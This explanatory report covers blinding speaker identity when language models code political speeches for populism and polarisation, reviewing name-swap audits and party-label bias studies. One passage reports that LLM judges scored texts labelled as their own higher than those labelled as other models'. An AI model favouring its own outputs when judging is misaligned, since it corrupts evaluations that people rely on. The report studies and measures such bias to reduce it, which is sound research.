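# Withholding speaker identity and prior knowledge when language models code political text

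## What the technique is and the bias it is meant to reduce

Coding, also called annotation, means assigning a label or a score to a text by a written rule. Political scientists code speeches, manifestos and social media posts to compare parties, countries and years on qualities that a word count misses, such as populism or hostility towards opponents. Trained people used to do nearly all of this work, which was slow and expensive. Many researchers now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can apply a rule written in ordinary language to thousands of texts in many languages.

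During training, a language model learns who many politicians are, which parties they belong to and what commentators think of them. When it codes a speech by a well-known leader, it may score the leader's reputation instead of the speech, and may do so more harshly for one side than for the other. One way to reduce this bias is to withhold the speaker's identity and instruct the model to base its score only on the text.

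### From codebook to score

The researcher starts with a codebook, which defines the concept, the scale and the requirements for each score. The researcher turns the codebook into a prompt, the written instruction given to the model, and adds one text. The model returns a score, often with a short justification, and a script repeats the process for the next text.

In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterley and colleagues (2025) built an unusually detailed prompt of this kind, about 65,000 tokens (word fragments) long. It covers the theory of populism, the grading method, the scoring rules, ten example speeches with the reasoning behind their scores, and directions for reaching a final score. They describe populism as a way of talking about politics that presents it as a moral struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt, conspiring elite. It has no fixed programme, so politicians on the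 left and right can both use it.

Their scale comes from holistic grading, which the political scientist Kirk Hawkins developed for human coders. The coder reads the whole speech and gives it one score between 0 and 2. A 0 means little or no populism, a 1 means clear populism that the speaker uses inconsistently or in a mild tone, and a 2 means strong populism throughout. Coders can use decimals. Among the example speeches, one by Barack Obama scores 0.3, one by Sarah Palin 1.5 and one by the Bolivian president Evo Morales 2.0. Other researchers choose smaller units. *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse* (2025), a study of Donald Trump's campaign speeches, labels individual sentences.

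Elite polarisation, as the term is used here, is hostility between politicians or parties as it appears in what they say about each other. Iakovlev (2025), in *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches*, measures it by having a model find every political actor mentioned in a speech and rate the speaker's attitude to each, from -5 (strong dislike) to +5 (strong liking). Iakovlev then averages each party's ratings of its opponents, giving more weight to the opponents that parliament mentions most. The score for the whole parliament combines these party averages by vote share and reverses the sign:

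polarisation score = −(sum over parties of vote share × average rating of opponents)

A higher score therefore means a more hostile parliament. Two parties can be far apart on policy and still score low if their members speak politely of each other.

### The two parts of the technique

A speaker's reputation is a poor guide to how any single speech should be scored. In Jung and colleagues' test material, human coders gave a campaign speech by the Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan a 2.0 and one of his international speeches a 0.2. A coder who relied on his reputation would have given both roughly the same score. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 1.70 and 0.18 on the two speeches at its highest reasoning setting, so it was clearly responding to the text in this case. Jung and colleagues still warn that large models can have strong prior expectations that override the evidence in the prompt on subjective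 tasks.

Sometimes a researcher wants those expectations. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) uses language models to place political actors in regions with little data, and the prompt includes the line "Score from your own knowledge of each actor." It collects what the model learned in training and uses no speeches. The same knowledge is a source of bias in a study of whether a leader's speeches became more populist after the leader lost an election, because a score that follows the leader's reputation will tend to miss the change.

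The two prompts below, written for illustration with an invented politician, show the technique at its simplest. The ordinary version identifies the speaker:

> Score the speech below for populism from 0 to 2, following the codebook. The speaker is Anna Keller, leader of the National Renewal party. She gave the speech at a campaign rally.

The blinded version does not:

> Score the speech below for populism from 0 to 2, following the codebook. A politician gave the speech at a campaign rally. Judge only the words of the speech. Do not use anything you know or suspect about the speaker's identity or party.

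Replacing the name and party with "a politician" withholds the speaker's identity, and the last two sentences tell the model not to use prior knowledge. A researcher can use either measure alone. Withholding identity removes a cue, meaning a name, party label or other sign of who is speaking that a coder can use in place of the text. The instruction matters when the model can still work out the speaker from the speech itself, and its success depends on whether the model can set aside what it has recognised.

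When a speech itself identifies the speaker, as in "As leader of National Renewal, I promise you", the researcher has to mask the text as well as change the prompt, by deleting or replacing such phrases. Example speeches in a long prompt need the same attention. The four American examples that Jung and colleagues used are by Obama (0.3), George W. Bush (0.0), Ted Cruz (0.8) and Palin (1.5). A model that recognises the speakers learns a little about which party's politicians score high, as well as about populism.

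### Why one-sided error does the damage

Suppose that two parties are equally populist, with a correct average of 0.5 each, and that the model makes one of two mistakes.

| | Party A | Party B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model adds 0.2 to every speech | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Model adds 0.2 to Party A's speeches only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Adding 0.2 everywhere makes both parties look more populist than they are, which matters to anyone who wants the level itself or counts the speeches above some threshold. It does not disturb the comparison. Adding 0.2 to one side creates a difference that does not exist, and had Party B really been 0.2 more populist, the same mistake would have hidden a real one. In general:

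measured gap = true gap + (average error for A − average error for B)

The term in brackets is the partisan skew. Random errors tend to cancel out over a thousand speeches, but an error that always favours the same side does not shrink as the sample grows. A larger sample only makes the false gap look more certain.

Both patterns appear in real data. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used language models to label comments on German parties' TikTok videos as anti-immigrant or not. When the researchers split the single question into two narrower ones, the shift was close to uniform: the anti-immigrant rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points for every party, and the order of the parties held. The gap between model and human labels, however, varied by party. All four model set-ups produced a higher rate for comments under the videos of the centre-right CDU/CSU (24.9% to 37.6%) than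 for those under the videos of the far-right AfD (21.6% to 29.7%). Crowd workers, who labelled a subset of 5,000 comments, found roughly similar rates for all parties and did not put the CDU/CSU above the AfD. The two sets of labels would therefore lead to different conclusions about how the parties rank. Crowd workers also make mistakes, so the disagreement alone does not prove the models wrong.

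One-sided error can also distort a trend. If a model rates one party's remarks about its opponents 0.5 points too hostile, and that party has 30% of the vote, the error adds 0.15 to the polarisation score under Iakovlev's formula. If the party's share grows to 40%, the error adds 0.20, and parliament appears to have grown more hostile even though nobody has spoken differently.

### Where the skew comes from

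The technique is meant to reduce bias caused by the speaker's name. If a model scores the same words differently when only the named speaker changes, the name caused the difference. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, found this kind of effect when language models playing Spanish voters judged anonymised posts under different party leaders' names. Party labels sway human coders too.

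A model's response to content can also skew its coding, even when no speaker is named. It may treat one side's vocabulary or favourite topics as more extreme than a trained coder would. The TikTok study offers a similar explanation for its odd ranking, noting that CDU/CSU videos often deal with migration policy and so attract comments about migration from both supporters and critics. A model's familiarity with a party's language could also matter. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) tests whether models predict the wording of some parties' speeches and manifestos less well than others', after evening out the lengths of the texts. If a model predicts a party's wording poorly, that is a reason to check how well it codes the party's texts, though poor prediction does not by itself show poor coding.

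The way a model uses the scale can have the same result. Jung and colleagues found that most models compress it, scoring speeches near 0 too high and speeches near 2 too low. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored the twelve test speeches an average of only 0.10 below the human coders. Calculated from the published scores, its error was +0.03 for the British prime minister David Cameron and −0.24 for Erdoğan. The human coders put the two men 1.45 points apart, and the model put them 1.18 apart. With four speeches per leader, this is only an illustration, and it does not rule out some effect of reputation. But compression alone would produce the pattern, even with every name removed.

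The codebook can also introduce bias. If its examples of a "corrupt elite" are all bankers and corporations, a model that follows it will flag a left-wing speaker who attacks billionaires but may miss a right-wing speaker who attacks judges, journalists and civil servants in the same moral terms. This kind of bias is the hardest to detect because researchers usually check the model against a human benchmark, a sample of the same texts scored by trained coders who normally use the same codebook. The model and the coders can then agree closely while making the same mistakes. Correcting this bias requires a better codebook, since withholding the speaker's name does not affect it.

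### Who has used it

Iakovlev comes closest to a working example for polarisation. The prompt introduces each text as a speech "delivered in Hungary in 2016 by a politician", with the country and year changed as needed, and leaves out the speaker's name, party and the exact date. Iakovlev acknowledges in a footnote that these details might help the model extract more, but omits them because they could "bias the LLM's responses to attribute antipathy to out-groups". For example, a model told that a speaker belongs to the opposition may report hostility to the government because of the speaker's affiliation rather than the text.

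The printed prompt withholds the speaker's identity but doesn't tell the model to ignore prior knowledge. Iakovlev includes the country and year because they help the model draw on what it knows. The speech also keeps the names of the politicians under discussion, because the task is to rate attitudes towards them. A speech that attacks Viktor Orbán by name gives a fair hint about which side the speaker is on. A separate step after the scoring matches the people mentioned to their parties. Iakovlev separated it for efficiency, but it also means the model doesn't have to be asked about party membership while it rates hostility.

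The main text of Iakovlev's article reports no run with the names included, so readers can't tell from it whether leaving them out helped. Iakovlev does compare the model's ratings with a human coder's, and finds an average error of 0.85 points in Hungary, 1.48 in the United Kingdom and 1.53 in Italy. Those figures pool all the parties in a country, so an error that falls mostly on one party would not stand out.

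The one direct comparison comes from research on policy positions. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, had models summarise 235 party manifestos issue by issue and then score the summaries from 1 to 7. The scoring prompts told the models to rely solely on the summaries because of concern about "data leakage", where a model might recall a party's position from training instead of finding it in the text. The researchers then deleted all party names and abbreviations from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old at 0.99, and the researchers concluded that party names had no meaningful influence.

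That is good evidence that names did not drive the scores in general, but weaker evidence about partisan skew. Fewer than half of the summaries contained a party name, so most of the texts were the same in both runs. The deletion also came after a model had read and summarised the original manifesto. Correlation is also insensitive to small shifts. If scores on a 1 to 7 scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, adding 0.2 to half the parties still leaves a correlation above 0.99. The average change for each party, or for left and right, would have shown any skew more clearly.

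Benoit and colleagues have another argument that the models' scores came from the text and not from prior knowledge of the parties. The scores agreed closely with surveys of country experts on most issues, but much less on decentralisation. Manifestos almost never oppose decentralisation, whatever the experts believe about the party. A model relying on a party's reputation should have matched the experts on that issue too.

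*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) uses a milder form of withholding. It has GPT-4o rate segments from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative). The prompt describes each segment only as "a news transcript from a TV show", without the channel or presenter, and asks for a rating based on the language, framing or viewpoints in the text. The scores correlated at 0.92 with human ratings of 250 segments, which supports their overall accuracy but does not show how much leaving out the channel contributed.

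There is almost no evidence on how hiding the speaker affects populism scores. Jung and colleagues describe no step that hides the speaker. Neither does *POPOLARE*, a project that used Google's Gemini to label Italian Senate speeches for populism and checked it on 50 hand-labelled texts. (Its "polarisation" is a left, centre or right label, not hostility between politicians.) So neither offers a comparison of scores with and without the speaker's identity.

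The choice of benchmark can make this bias harder to notice. In *Measuring Populism and its Sub-Dimensions Using Large Language Models*, Werner checks model scores partly against expert surveys that rate how populist each party is. Jung and colleagues point out that these experts often have firm prior views about who counts as populist, so a model that scored parties' reputations instead of their texts would do well on that test. Werner also compares the model's scores for the components of populism with human coding of texts, which is a better safeguard provided the coders did not know whose words they were reading.

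## Testing whether a politician's name changes the score

A name swap tests whether a name changes the model's score. The researcher shows the model the same text several times, under different names and under none, and compares the scores. A human benchmark can show that a model scores one party's speeches too high, but not that the party's name is the reason, because the speeches also differ in content.

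### How a name swap works

The first step is to choose texts whose correct label does not depend on the speaker. "Judges and bankers have stolen this country from its decent people" fits the definition of populism whoever says it, so if a model's score for it changes with the name, at least one of the scores is wrong. "We will finish the job we started" is unsuitable because its meaning depends on whether a prime minister or an opposition leader says it, so a model that changes its score with the name may be right.

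Next, the researcher makes a version of each text for each name in the test, plus one with no name. Suppose a speech scores 1.2 under a left-wing leader's name and 1.4 under a right-wing leader's. If the no-name version scores 1.2, the right-wing name raised the score. If it scores 1.4, the left-wing name lowered it. The no-name version also shows effects that all the names share, such as the drop in support that Yeste and colleagues found whenever they attached a leader's name to an anonymous post.

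Apart from the name, everything has to stay the same, including the codebook, the model version, the settings and the order of the texts. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) shows how easily scores move even when no name changes. Five chatbot set-ups scored 40 actions by American presidents from -5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Back-to-back runs of the same prompt differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action, depending on the chatbot. Scores differed more from one day to the next, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list each day. Three of the services also changed during the month, with little or no sign of it in the interface. A researcher who scores the named texts one week and the unnamed texts the next could therefore mistake a software update for a name effect. Alternating between named and unnamed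 texts, and scoring each more than once, guards against this.

The last step is to subtract the no-name score from the named score for each text and average the differences by party or ideology:

name effect for a party = average of (score with a name from that party − score with no name)

The name can be the speaker's or that of someone the speaker discusses. A study of polarisation may need to test both, since a prompt like Iakovlev's hides the speaker's identity but leaves in the names of the opponents they attack.

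### The audit of 984 politicians

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested the names of 984 politicians, from the far left to the far right, who appear often in the news. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of four tasks, with an X where the name would go. They put every name into every sentence and gave the results to 16 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), in three languages and four prompt formats. This produced 784 million data points for politicians, and similar tests on countries and companies brought the total to 1.9 billion.

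The four tasks were to label the sentiment towards the politician, the quality of the politician's leadership, the seriousness of an ethical lapse and the intent behind a policy. Each sentence contains enough evidence to determine the label. In one sentence, X takes money from the car lobby and then introduces a law that favours particular companies, so the correct label for intent is "Lobbying", whoever X is.

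The intent task has three labels, and each carries a weight: "Public Good" (3), "Populism" (2) and "Lobbying" (1). The raw score for a name is the average weight, using the probabilities that the model gives to the labels. With invented figures for two politicians in the same sentence:

| | Public Good (3) | Populism (2) | Lobbying (1) | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.75 |
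| Politician B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.60 |

Some sentences are more sensitive to names than others, so Elbouanani and colleagues put the scores on a common scale:

bias score = (raw score for this name − average for all names) ÷ standard deviation across names

If the average for all 984 names is 2.70 and the standard deviation is 0.10, politician A gets +0.5 and politician B gets −1.0. A politician's score for a task is the average over all the sentences in that task, and the overall score is the average over the tasks. A positive score means the name shifts the model towards the more favourable labels.

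A bias score compares a name with other names, not with a version without a name, so the audit cannot distinguish a penalty for the right from a bonus for the left. The score is also expressed in standard deviations, not points on the label scale. In the example, B's score of −1.0 looks large, but "Public Good" is the most probable label for both politicians, so a researcher who recorded only the top label would see no difference between them.

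Politicians of the centre, centre-left and left averaged 0.040, and those of the right and far right averaged −0.052. This gap of 0.092 is small next to the differences between some individuals. The gap between Donald Trump (−0.87) and Joe Biden (+0.37) is more than 13 times as large. The gap between the groups is nevertheless consistent, with their averages 0.961 pooled standard deviations apart, a large effect by the usual convention.

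Gender explains about a tenth of the gap. Women scored 0.075 and men −0.019, and women make up about 23% of the centre-to-left group but only 13% of the right and far-right group. This difference in the share of women would produce a gap of roughly 0.01.

The intent task is the most relevant to this report because "Populism" is one of its labels. Far-right politicians averaged −0.131 on this task, against 0.017 for everyone else. Elbouanani and colleagues describe this as a strong association with labels such as "Populism" and "Lobbying". The score alone cannot distinguish these two labels, because moving 0.2 of the probability from "Public Good" to "Populism" lowers the raw score by 0.2, and so does moving 0.1 from "Public Good" to "Lobbying". "Populism" in this task also describes a motive for a policy rather than a way of talking about politics. The result therefore does not measure a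 name effect in populism coding, but it is a good reason to test for one.

On leadership, the far right did slightly better than the rest, at 0.017 against −0.003. The direction of a far-right name's effect therefore depends on the question, and a researcher cannot assume that a name effect found in one task will have the same direction in another.

Average bias, ignoring direction, was higher in larger models (0.105) than in smaller ones (0.076). It was also slightly higher when prompts included worked examples than when they didn't (0.092 against 0.074), and when labels were numbers rather than words (0.088 against 0.076). Those two choices also gave the most accurate labels. For politicians, F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.774 with both and 0.610 with neither. A researcher who picks the most accurate prompt may therefore accept a little more bias without noticing. No prompt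 format reversed the overall pattern.

The audit's reliance on invented single sentences is an obvious weakness. Elbouanani and colleagues checked them against real news sentences and tweets, and the politicians' bias scores on the invented and real texts mostly correlated above 0.8. But GPT-5.1 rewrote some of the real sentences to remove clues to the person's identity, and none of the texts was as long as a speech. A full speech gives a model far more evidence besides the name, but also more passages where the politician's reputation could affect its reading. Which of these matters more can't be determined from the audit.

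The politician in these sentences is the person described, not the speaker, so the audit is more relevant to names left inside a text than to a speaker's name in a prompt. The audit also tested only open-weight models dating from December 2023 to April 2025, so its results do not cover the GPT, Claude or Gemini models that many researchers use to code text.

The audit tested one simple remedy, leaving the X in place of the name. Accuracy did not change significantly, but the remedy may still have worked, because a name effect that raises some scores and lowers others can be hidden in overall accuracy.

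### Party names on parliamentary motions

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote for or against real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The basic prompt presented the motion without naming a party, and the other versions described it as a motion "from" a particular party. They tested each motion once under the name of each party in its parliament.

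Their Entity Bias Index counts a vote for the motion as 1 and a vote against as 0:

index for a party = average of (vote with the party's name − vote with no party) × 100%

If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions with no party named, and 540 when the same motions carry one party's name, that party's index is −6%. Because the index is a net figure, it can understate how many votes the name changed. The model might have dropped its support for 100 motions and gained support for 40 others, for a total of 140 changed votes. Chen and colleagues chart positive and negative bias separately, which helps show this.

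| Country | Motions | Parties | Clearest negative bias | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 15 | VVD, SGP, PVV and FvD, all on the right or far right | Llama2-7B favoured BBB, an agrarian populist party, as well as parties on the left |
| Norway | 10,584 | 9 | The Conservatives (H) and the Progress Party (FrP) | Mistral-7B was negative towards nearly every party |
| Spain | 2,480 | 10 | The People's Party (PP) and Vox | Llama2-7B and Falcon3-7B were positive towards every party; DeepSeek-7B was negative towards almost all |

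Negative bias against the right was the most consistent result, and GPT-4o mini showed it strongly in all three countries. Positive bias was weaker and often had little to do with ideology. Models built for one country's language did not favour that country's parties in any coherent way. For example, NorskGPT, a Norwegian model, was positive towards one left-wing party and negative towards another.

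However, voting on a motion differs from coding a text, where a codebook defines what counts as a correct score. A vote expresses the model's own preference, so it has no correct answer. Knowing the sponsor may even help a voter work out a motion's real purpose. A model could oppose more motions under Vox's name and still score Vox's speeches accurately for populism. The study does show that party names alone can change a model's answers on thousands of real motions, but most of the models were small, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini are now much less capable than current models.

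### News outlets and other named sources

Two experiments from 2025 changed the stated source of a text, but none of the sources were politicians. The one on news outlets is closer to coding, because the models had to label real articles. In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) asked models whether an article leaned left, centre or right. Each model was given each article once without a source and once under each of nine outlets' names, including The Guardian, BBC News and Fox News. The test used 4,500 articles from one dataset and 1,273 from another.

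All six main models tended to move the label towards the outlet's known leaning. Park and Kim measured the size of the shifts and how often their direction matched the outlet's reputation, each on a scale from 0 to 1. On the larger dataset, GPT-4.1 had the smallest shifts (0.266, against 0.358 to 0.479 for the others), but they matched the outlet's reputation about as often as the other models' shifts did (0.532). Invented outlet names that sounded partisan also affected the labels.

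Park and Kim combine size and direction into a single score, which can mislead. By their formula, a model that ignored outlet names would score about 0.24 instead of 0, because leaving the label unchanged raises the score when the outlet is centrist. The combined score can also fall while most of the problem remains. After they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the prompt to reduce the bias, Qwen2.5-72B's score dropped from 0.529 to 0.279, but the size of its shifts fell only from 0.439 to 0.385. The outlet's name still changed the labels almost as much, but the changes followed the outlet's reputation less often. With the same prompt, Gemma-2-27B had a higher combined score, 0.362, although the size of its shifts had dropped from 0.479 to 0.178. Reporting size and direction separately in name-swap tests would make these differences visible.

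Articles without a strong slant of their own were the most open to influence. This matters for populism coding because many speeches fall between a clear 0 and a clear 2. It also suggests that Elbouanani and colleagues, whose sentences were written to have one clear answer, may have measured a smaller effect than a researcher would find with ambiguous text. Both studies found more bias in larger models. Their results differ on instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Bias rose with it in the outlet test and fell very slightly in the audit of politicians.

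Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested agreement instead of labels. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, then all four rated their agreement with each one from 0% to 100%. Each statement appeared once with no source and once with each of nine sources, such as "a person", "a person from France" and the name of another AI model, which gave 192,000 ratings.

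Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. Most sources changed it very little. For example, naming "a person" as the author raised the ratings of OpenAI's o3-mini by 0.67 percentage points. The exception was "a person from China", which lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.18 points overall and 24.43 points on international relations.

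The models' explanations suggest that they marked some statements down because the views did not fit the speaker, not simply because of bias against the source. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" but at 0% when it came from "a person from China", because a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of an argument for publicly funded healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the speaker was described as American.

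A name swap with real speeches can run into the same problem. Putting a right-wing leader's name on a socialist's speech creates a mismatch that would almost never occur in a real dataset, and the model may be reacting to that mismatch. It is therefore useful to compare each speech under its true name with the same speech under no name, as well as under other people's names. The true-name comparison shows how much the name matters in ordinary use. Germani and Spitale give the public similar advice in a press release on the science news service idw. They suggest asking the question once with the source and once without, and treating any change as a warning.

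### Models released in 2026

The four experiments above all used models from 2025 or earlier. Tests on newer models give only indirect evidence about politicians' names, and the results are mixed.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) changed the stated author of texts that models rated for qualities such as originality and coherence. The label named either the rating model or a different AI model. All ten models gave higher scores to texts labelled as their own than to texts labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores for texts under their own names, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for texts under other models' names. A label can therefore still change recent models' scores when the text stays the same. But a model's treatment of its own name may be a special case, and the study provides little evidence about how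 models treat the names of left-wing and right-wing politicians.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) found almost no effect in a more political setting. It used Claude to judge pairs of model responses about international conflicts, then repeated this with the countries' identities masked. Agreement between the masked and unmasked scores was 0.97, where 1 would mean identical scores. As a baseline, two unmasked runs agreed at 0.99, so masking changed little beyond the normal variation between runs. A single figure for all countries could still hide a shift that affected only one of them.

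In Vasilyev's study, chatbots including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6 scored the actions of Democratic presidents much higher than Trump's. The average was +2.65 for Barack Obama and +2.04 for Biden, against −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. The prompt had told the chatbots to judge each action independently of any overall view of the administration. Vasilyev did not swap any names, and the actions themselves were different, so the gap may reflect the president, the policy or both.

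### From shifted labels to skewed party comparisons

These experiments show that names can change a model's output when the text stays the same. Concluding that published comparisons between parties are skewed against the right requires several further steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The model must have seen the speakers' names or worked out from the text who was speaking. Iakovlev's prompt, for example, did not name the speaker.

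The effect found in the test must also carry over to the coding task. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), which repeated an Austrian experiment with party labels, gives some reason to think it can. But far-right names got a better result on leadership, which shows that even the direction of the effect can change with the question. The coding task also differs in using long speeches. GPT-5 gave two of Erdoğan's speeches very different scores, which suggests that a full text can outweigh a speaker's reputation.

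Adding names changes the gap between two parties only if it affects their average scores differently. If it raises Party A's average by 0.10 and Party B's by 0.08, the gap changes by only 0.02, and counting the changed scores would make the problem look much worse than it is.

Finally, the difference has to be large enough to matter. The audit's gaps are in standard deviations across names, and the size of that standard deviation in populism coding is unknown. The table below converts the gaps to points on a populism scale from 0 to 2, using two assumed standard deviations to illustrate how much the result depends on that choice.

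| Standard deviation across names | Left-right gap (0.092) | Biden-Trump gap (1.24) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 0.005 points | 0.06 points |
| 0.20 points | 0.02 points | 0.25 points |

A comparison of two broad groups with many speakers each would barely change in either case, but one between two famous leaders could be off by a quarter of a point, which is enough to alter a conclusion. Studies are therefore most at risk when they compare a few well-known politicians, use moderately populist texts and put the speaker's name in the prompt.

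So there is good reason to suspect studies of that kind, but no basis for correcting their results by some standard amount. The way to find out is to score the study's own texts again, with the true names and without them:

skew caused by names = name effect for Party A − name effect for Party B

A difference near zero is reassuring only if removing the name hid the speaker. If the model still recognises the speaker from the speech, the same bias can affect both scores and cancel out when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

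## Deciding what the model needs to know about the speaker

A name effect is an error only if the speaker's identity should not affect the score, and sometimes it should. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." The speaker could be promising better housing or more deportations. Most readers would decide which once they learned that the speaker belonged to a green party or a far-right one, and they would usually be right. A model that knows the party can do the same, so withholding the party may make the label worse.

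### The case for leaving identity in

How much the party should count depends on how clear the words are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an expectation with new evidence, expresses this as:

odds that the speaker wants restriction = odds for speakers from that party × weight of the words

The weight of a phrase is the probability that a speaker who wants restriction would say it, divided by the probability that a speaker who doesn't would. Suppose four in five of a party's politicians who speak ambiguously about immigration want restriction. The party alone then gives odds of 4 to 1 that the speaker wants restriction. Both kinds of speaker are equally likely to say "take care of the situation", so its weight is 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the label comes entirely from the party.

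A speaker's party hardly matters when the statement is clear enough. One Austrian statement used by Vallejo Vera and Driggers proposes incentives for people with a migration background to train as teachers. Human coders and models all labelled it positive when no party was named. If a speaker who wants restriction is 50 times less likely to say this, the odds that the speaker wants restriction fall from 4:1 to 4:50.

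Knowing the speaker helps most with ambiguous texts, but even a correct expectation about the speaker can distort a comparison between parties. Suppose two parties each make 100 ambiguous statements, and 80 of Party A's and 20 of Party B's are meant restrictively.

| | Correct labels | Party A restrictive | Party B restrictive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the speakers meant | | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
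| Party withheld, every statement coded "unclear" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Party known, likelier meaning chosen each time | 80% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Telling the model the speaker's party raises accuracy from 0% to 80% but widens the gap from 60 points to 100. Withholding the party hides the gap altogether, though the researcher can at least see from the many "unclear" codes that the texts cannot settle the question. A model that gave each of Party A's statements an 80% chance of being restrictive would get the average right. But the 80% would have come from outside the texts, so the study would only have recovered the model's prior estimate.

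Vallejo Vera and Driggers found signs of this rigid use of party labels. When they added the name of Austria's Social Democrats to statements that GPT-4o had labelled neutral, 18% of the labels changed to positive and none to negative. Human coders changed their labels in both directions at similar rates.

The argument for leaving identity in also assumes that what the model has learned about the speaker is correct, which researchers have little way of checking. As Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out, nobody can realistically read the training data or tell which words carry political associations, and these associations may differ between models and change with updates. Parties also change their positions. Denmark's Social Democrats adopted a much more restrictive immigration policy in the late 2010s, and a model that relied on the usual positions of social democrats would misread their ambiguous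 statements.

### Deciding what the score describes

Whether to withhold the speaker's identity depends on what the score is meant to describe. A useful test is whether the score should change if someone else said the same words.

If the answer is no, the score describes the words themselves. Jung and colleagues define populism as a way of talking about politics, so two identical speeches should get identical scores. The researcher should withhold the speaker's identity and let the model answer "unclear". Without that option, the model has to guess, and it may base its guess on what it infers about the speaker.

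If the answer is yes because the words would then mean something else, the score describes the speaker's intended meaning. The model then needs context, and the rest of the document is usually a better place to start than the speaker's name. In the Austrian experiment, the coders saw single statements from which the original researchers had removed references to the surrounding sentences, so the design caused some of the ambiguity.

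Background facts in the codebook can also help. One statement proposed a yearly assessment of how many immigrants Austria needed and with what qualifications. The models labelled it neutral, while the human coders labelled it negative. Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest that people who know Austrian politics recognise the question of how many and which immigrants to admit as a theme of anti-immigration policy. The instructions already mentioned Austria, so naming the country was not enough. A sentence in the codebook explaining the theme would give the model this knowledge without revealing the speaker. Every text would get the same explanation, and readers could check it.

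If the meaning is still unclear, the researcher can have the model code the texts again with the speaker's party included and report both sets of labels to show which ones depend on the party.

Finally, a score can describe the speaker's reputation. The model then needs the speaker's name but no text. Such a score is legitimate as long as nobody presents it as a finding about what the speaker said.

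### Hostility between parties in parliament

Iakovlev's measure of elite polarisation requires the names of the people being discussed, because the researcher must link every rating to a party. Hungarian speakers in 2011 might refer to the same man as "Orbán", "Prime Minister" or "miniszterelnök", and all three are assigned to his party, Fidesz. Making that link requires knowing the country and the year. Lists of names and offices, combined with name-recognition software, resolve about half of the references. A language model proposes parties for the rest, and a person checks the result. The index excludes remarks about "the government" or an institution that cannot be assigned to a party.

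The formula also uses the speaker's party, but only after the model has finished scoring. The researcher can therefore withhold the party from the model and add it to the finished ratings from parliamentary records.

Withholding the speaker's identity may still reduce accuracy somewhat, a loss Iakovlev accepts. "The Prime Minister has done a splendid job" is praise from an ally and probably sarcasm from an opponent. A whole speech usually makes the tone clear, but a short intervention may not.

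The study found that British Labour politicians became much less negative about other parties after entering government in 1997. In Italy, the Five Star Movement and the Lega became less negative when they took office together in 2018, while the Democratic Party, now in opposition, became the most negative of the three. A model given the speaker's party could produce this pattern by rating politicians as more negative just because they were in opposition. Leaving out the party is therefore a reasonable tradeoff, because it makes the finding more credible.

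Telling the model the country and year doesn't identify one speaker among hundreds of members of parliament, but it could bias the study's comparisons between countries and years. A model that associates Hungary in 2018 with bitter politics might read hostility into a neutral remark from that year. In general, the first thing to withhold is whatever defines the groups being compared. A study of parties should hide the party, and a study of trends should hide the date if the model can do the task without it.

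Iakovlev's index shows no rise in Britain during the Brexit years and only a weak reaction to Hungary's political crisis of 2006. This is some evidence that the model did not score each period by its reputation. If it had, the index would probably have shown a rise in Britain and a stronger reaction in Hungary. Rescoring a sample of speeches without giving the model the year would test this more directly.

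The opponents' names can also affect the ratings, since Elbouanani and colleagues found that changing the name of the person described can change a label. Replacing each name with a neutral placeholder such as "Politician 1" would reduce that risk. However, the researcher would then have to work out which references are to the same person before scoring, whereas Iakovlev does this afterwards.

### Populism in leaders' speeches

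Holistic grading does not need the speaker's name, because the evidence is all in the speech. Jung and colleagues do not say whether the model is given the name. Tamaki and Jung published the prompt as R code in *Large Language Model Prompt*, a page on the website of Team Populism, the research network that trains the human coders. The page does not describe what information the model receives about the speaker either. Anyone who reuses the code should check what the script sends with each speech, since a heading or file name containing the leader's name would identify the speaker.

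The country and year need more care when the speakers are heads of government. *Global Populism Database*, by Hawkins, Aguilar and colleagues, provides the human scores used as the benchmark and covers 1,240 speeches by 241 presidents and prime ministers from 74 countries. A country usually has only one head of government at a time, so "a speech by the head of government of Bolivia in 2008" identifies Evo Morales. The line giving the country and year, which Iakovlev can safely include for a member of parliament, would therefore undo the blinding here.

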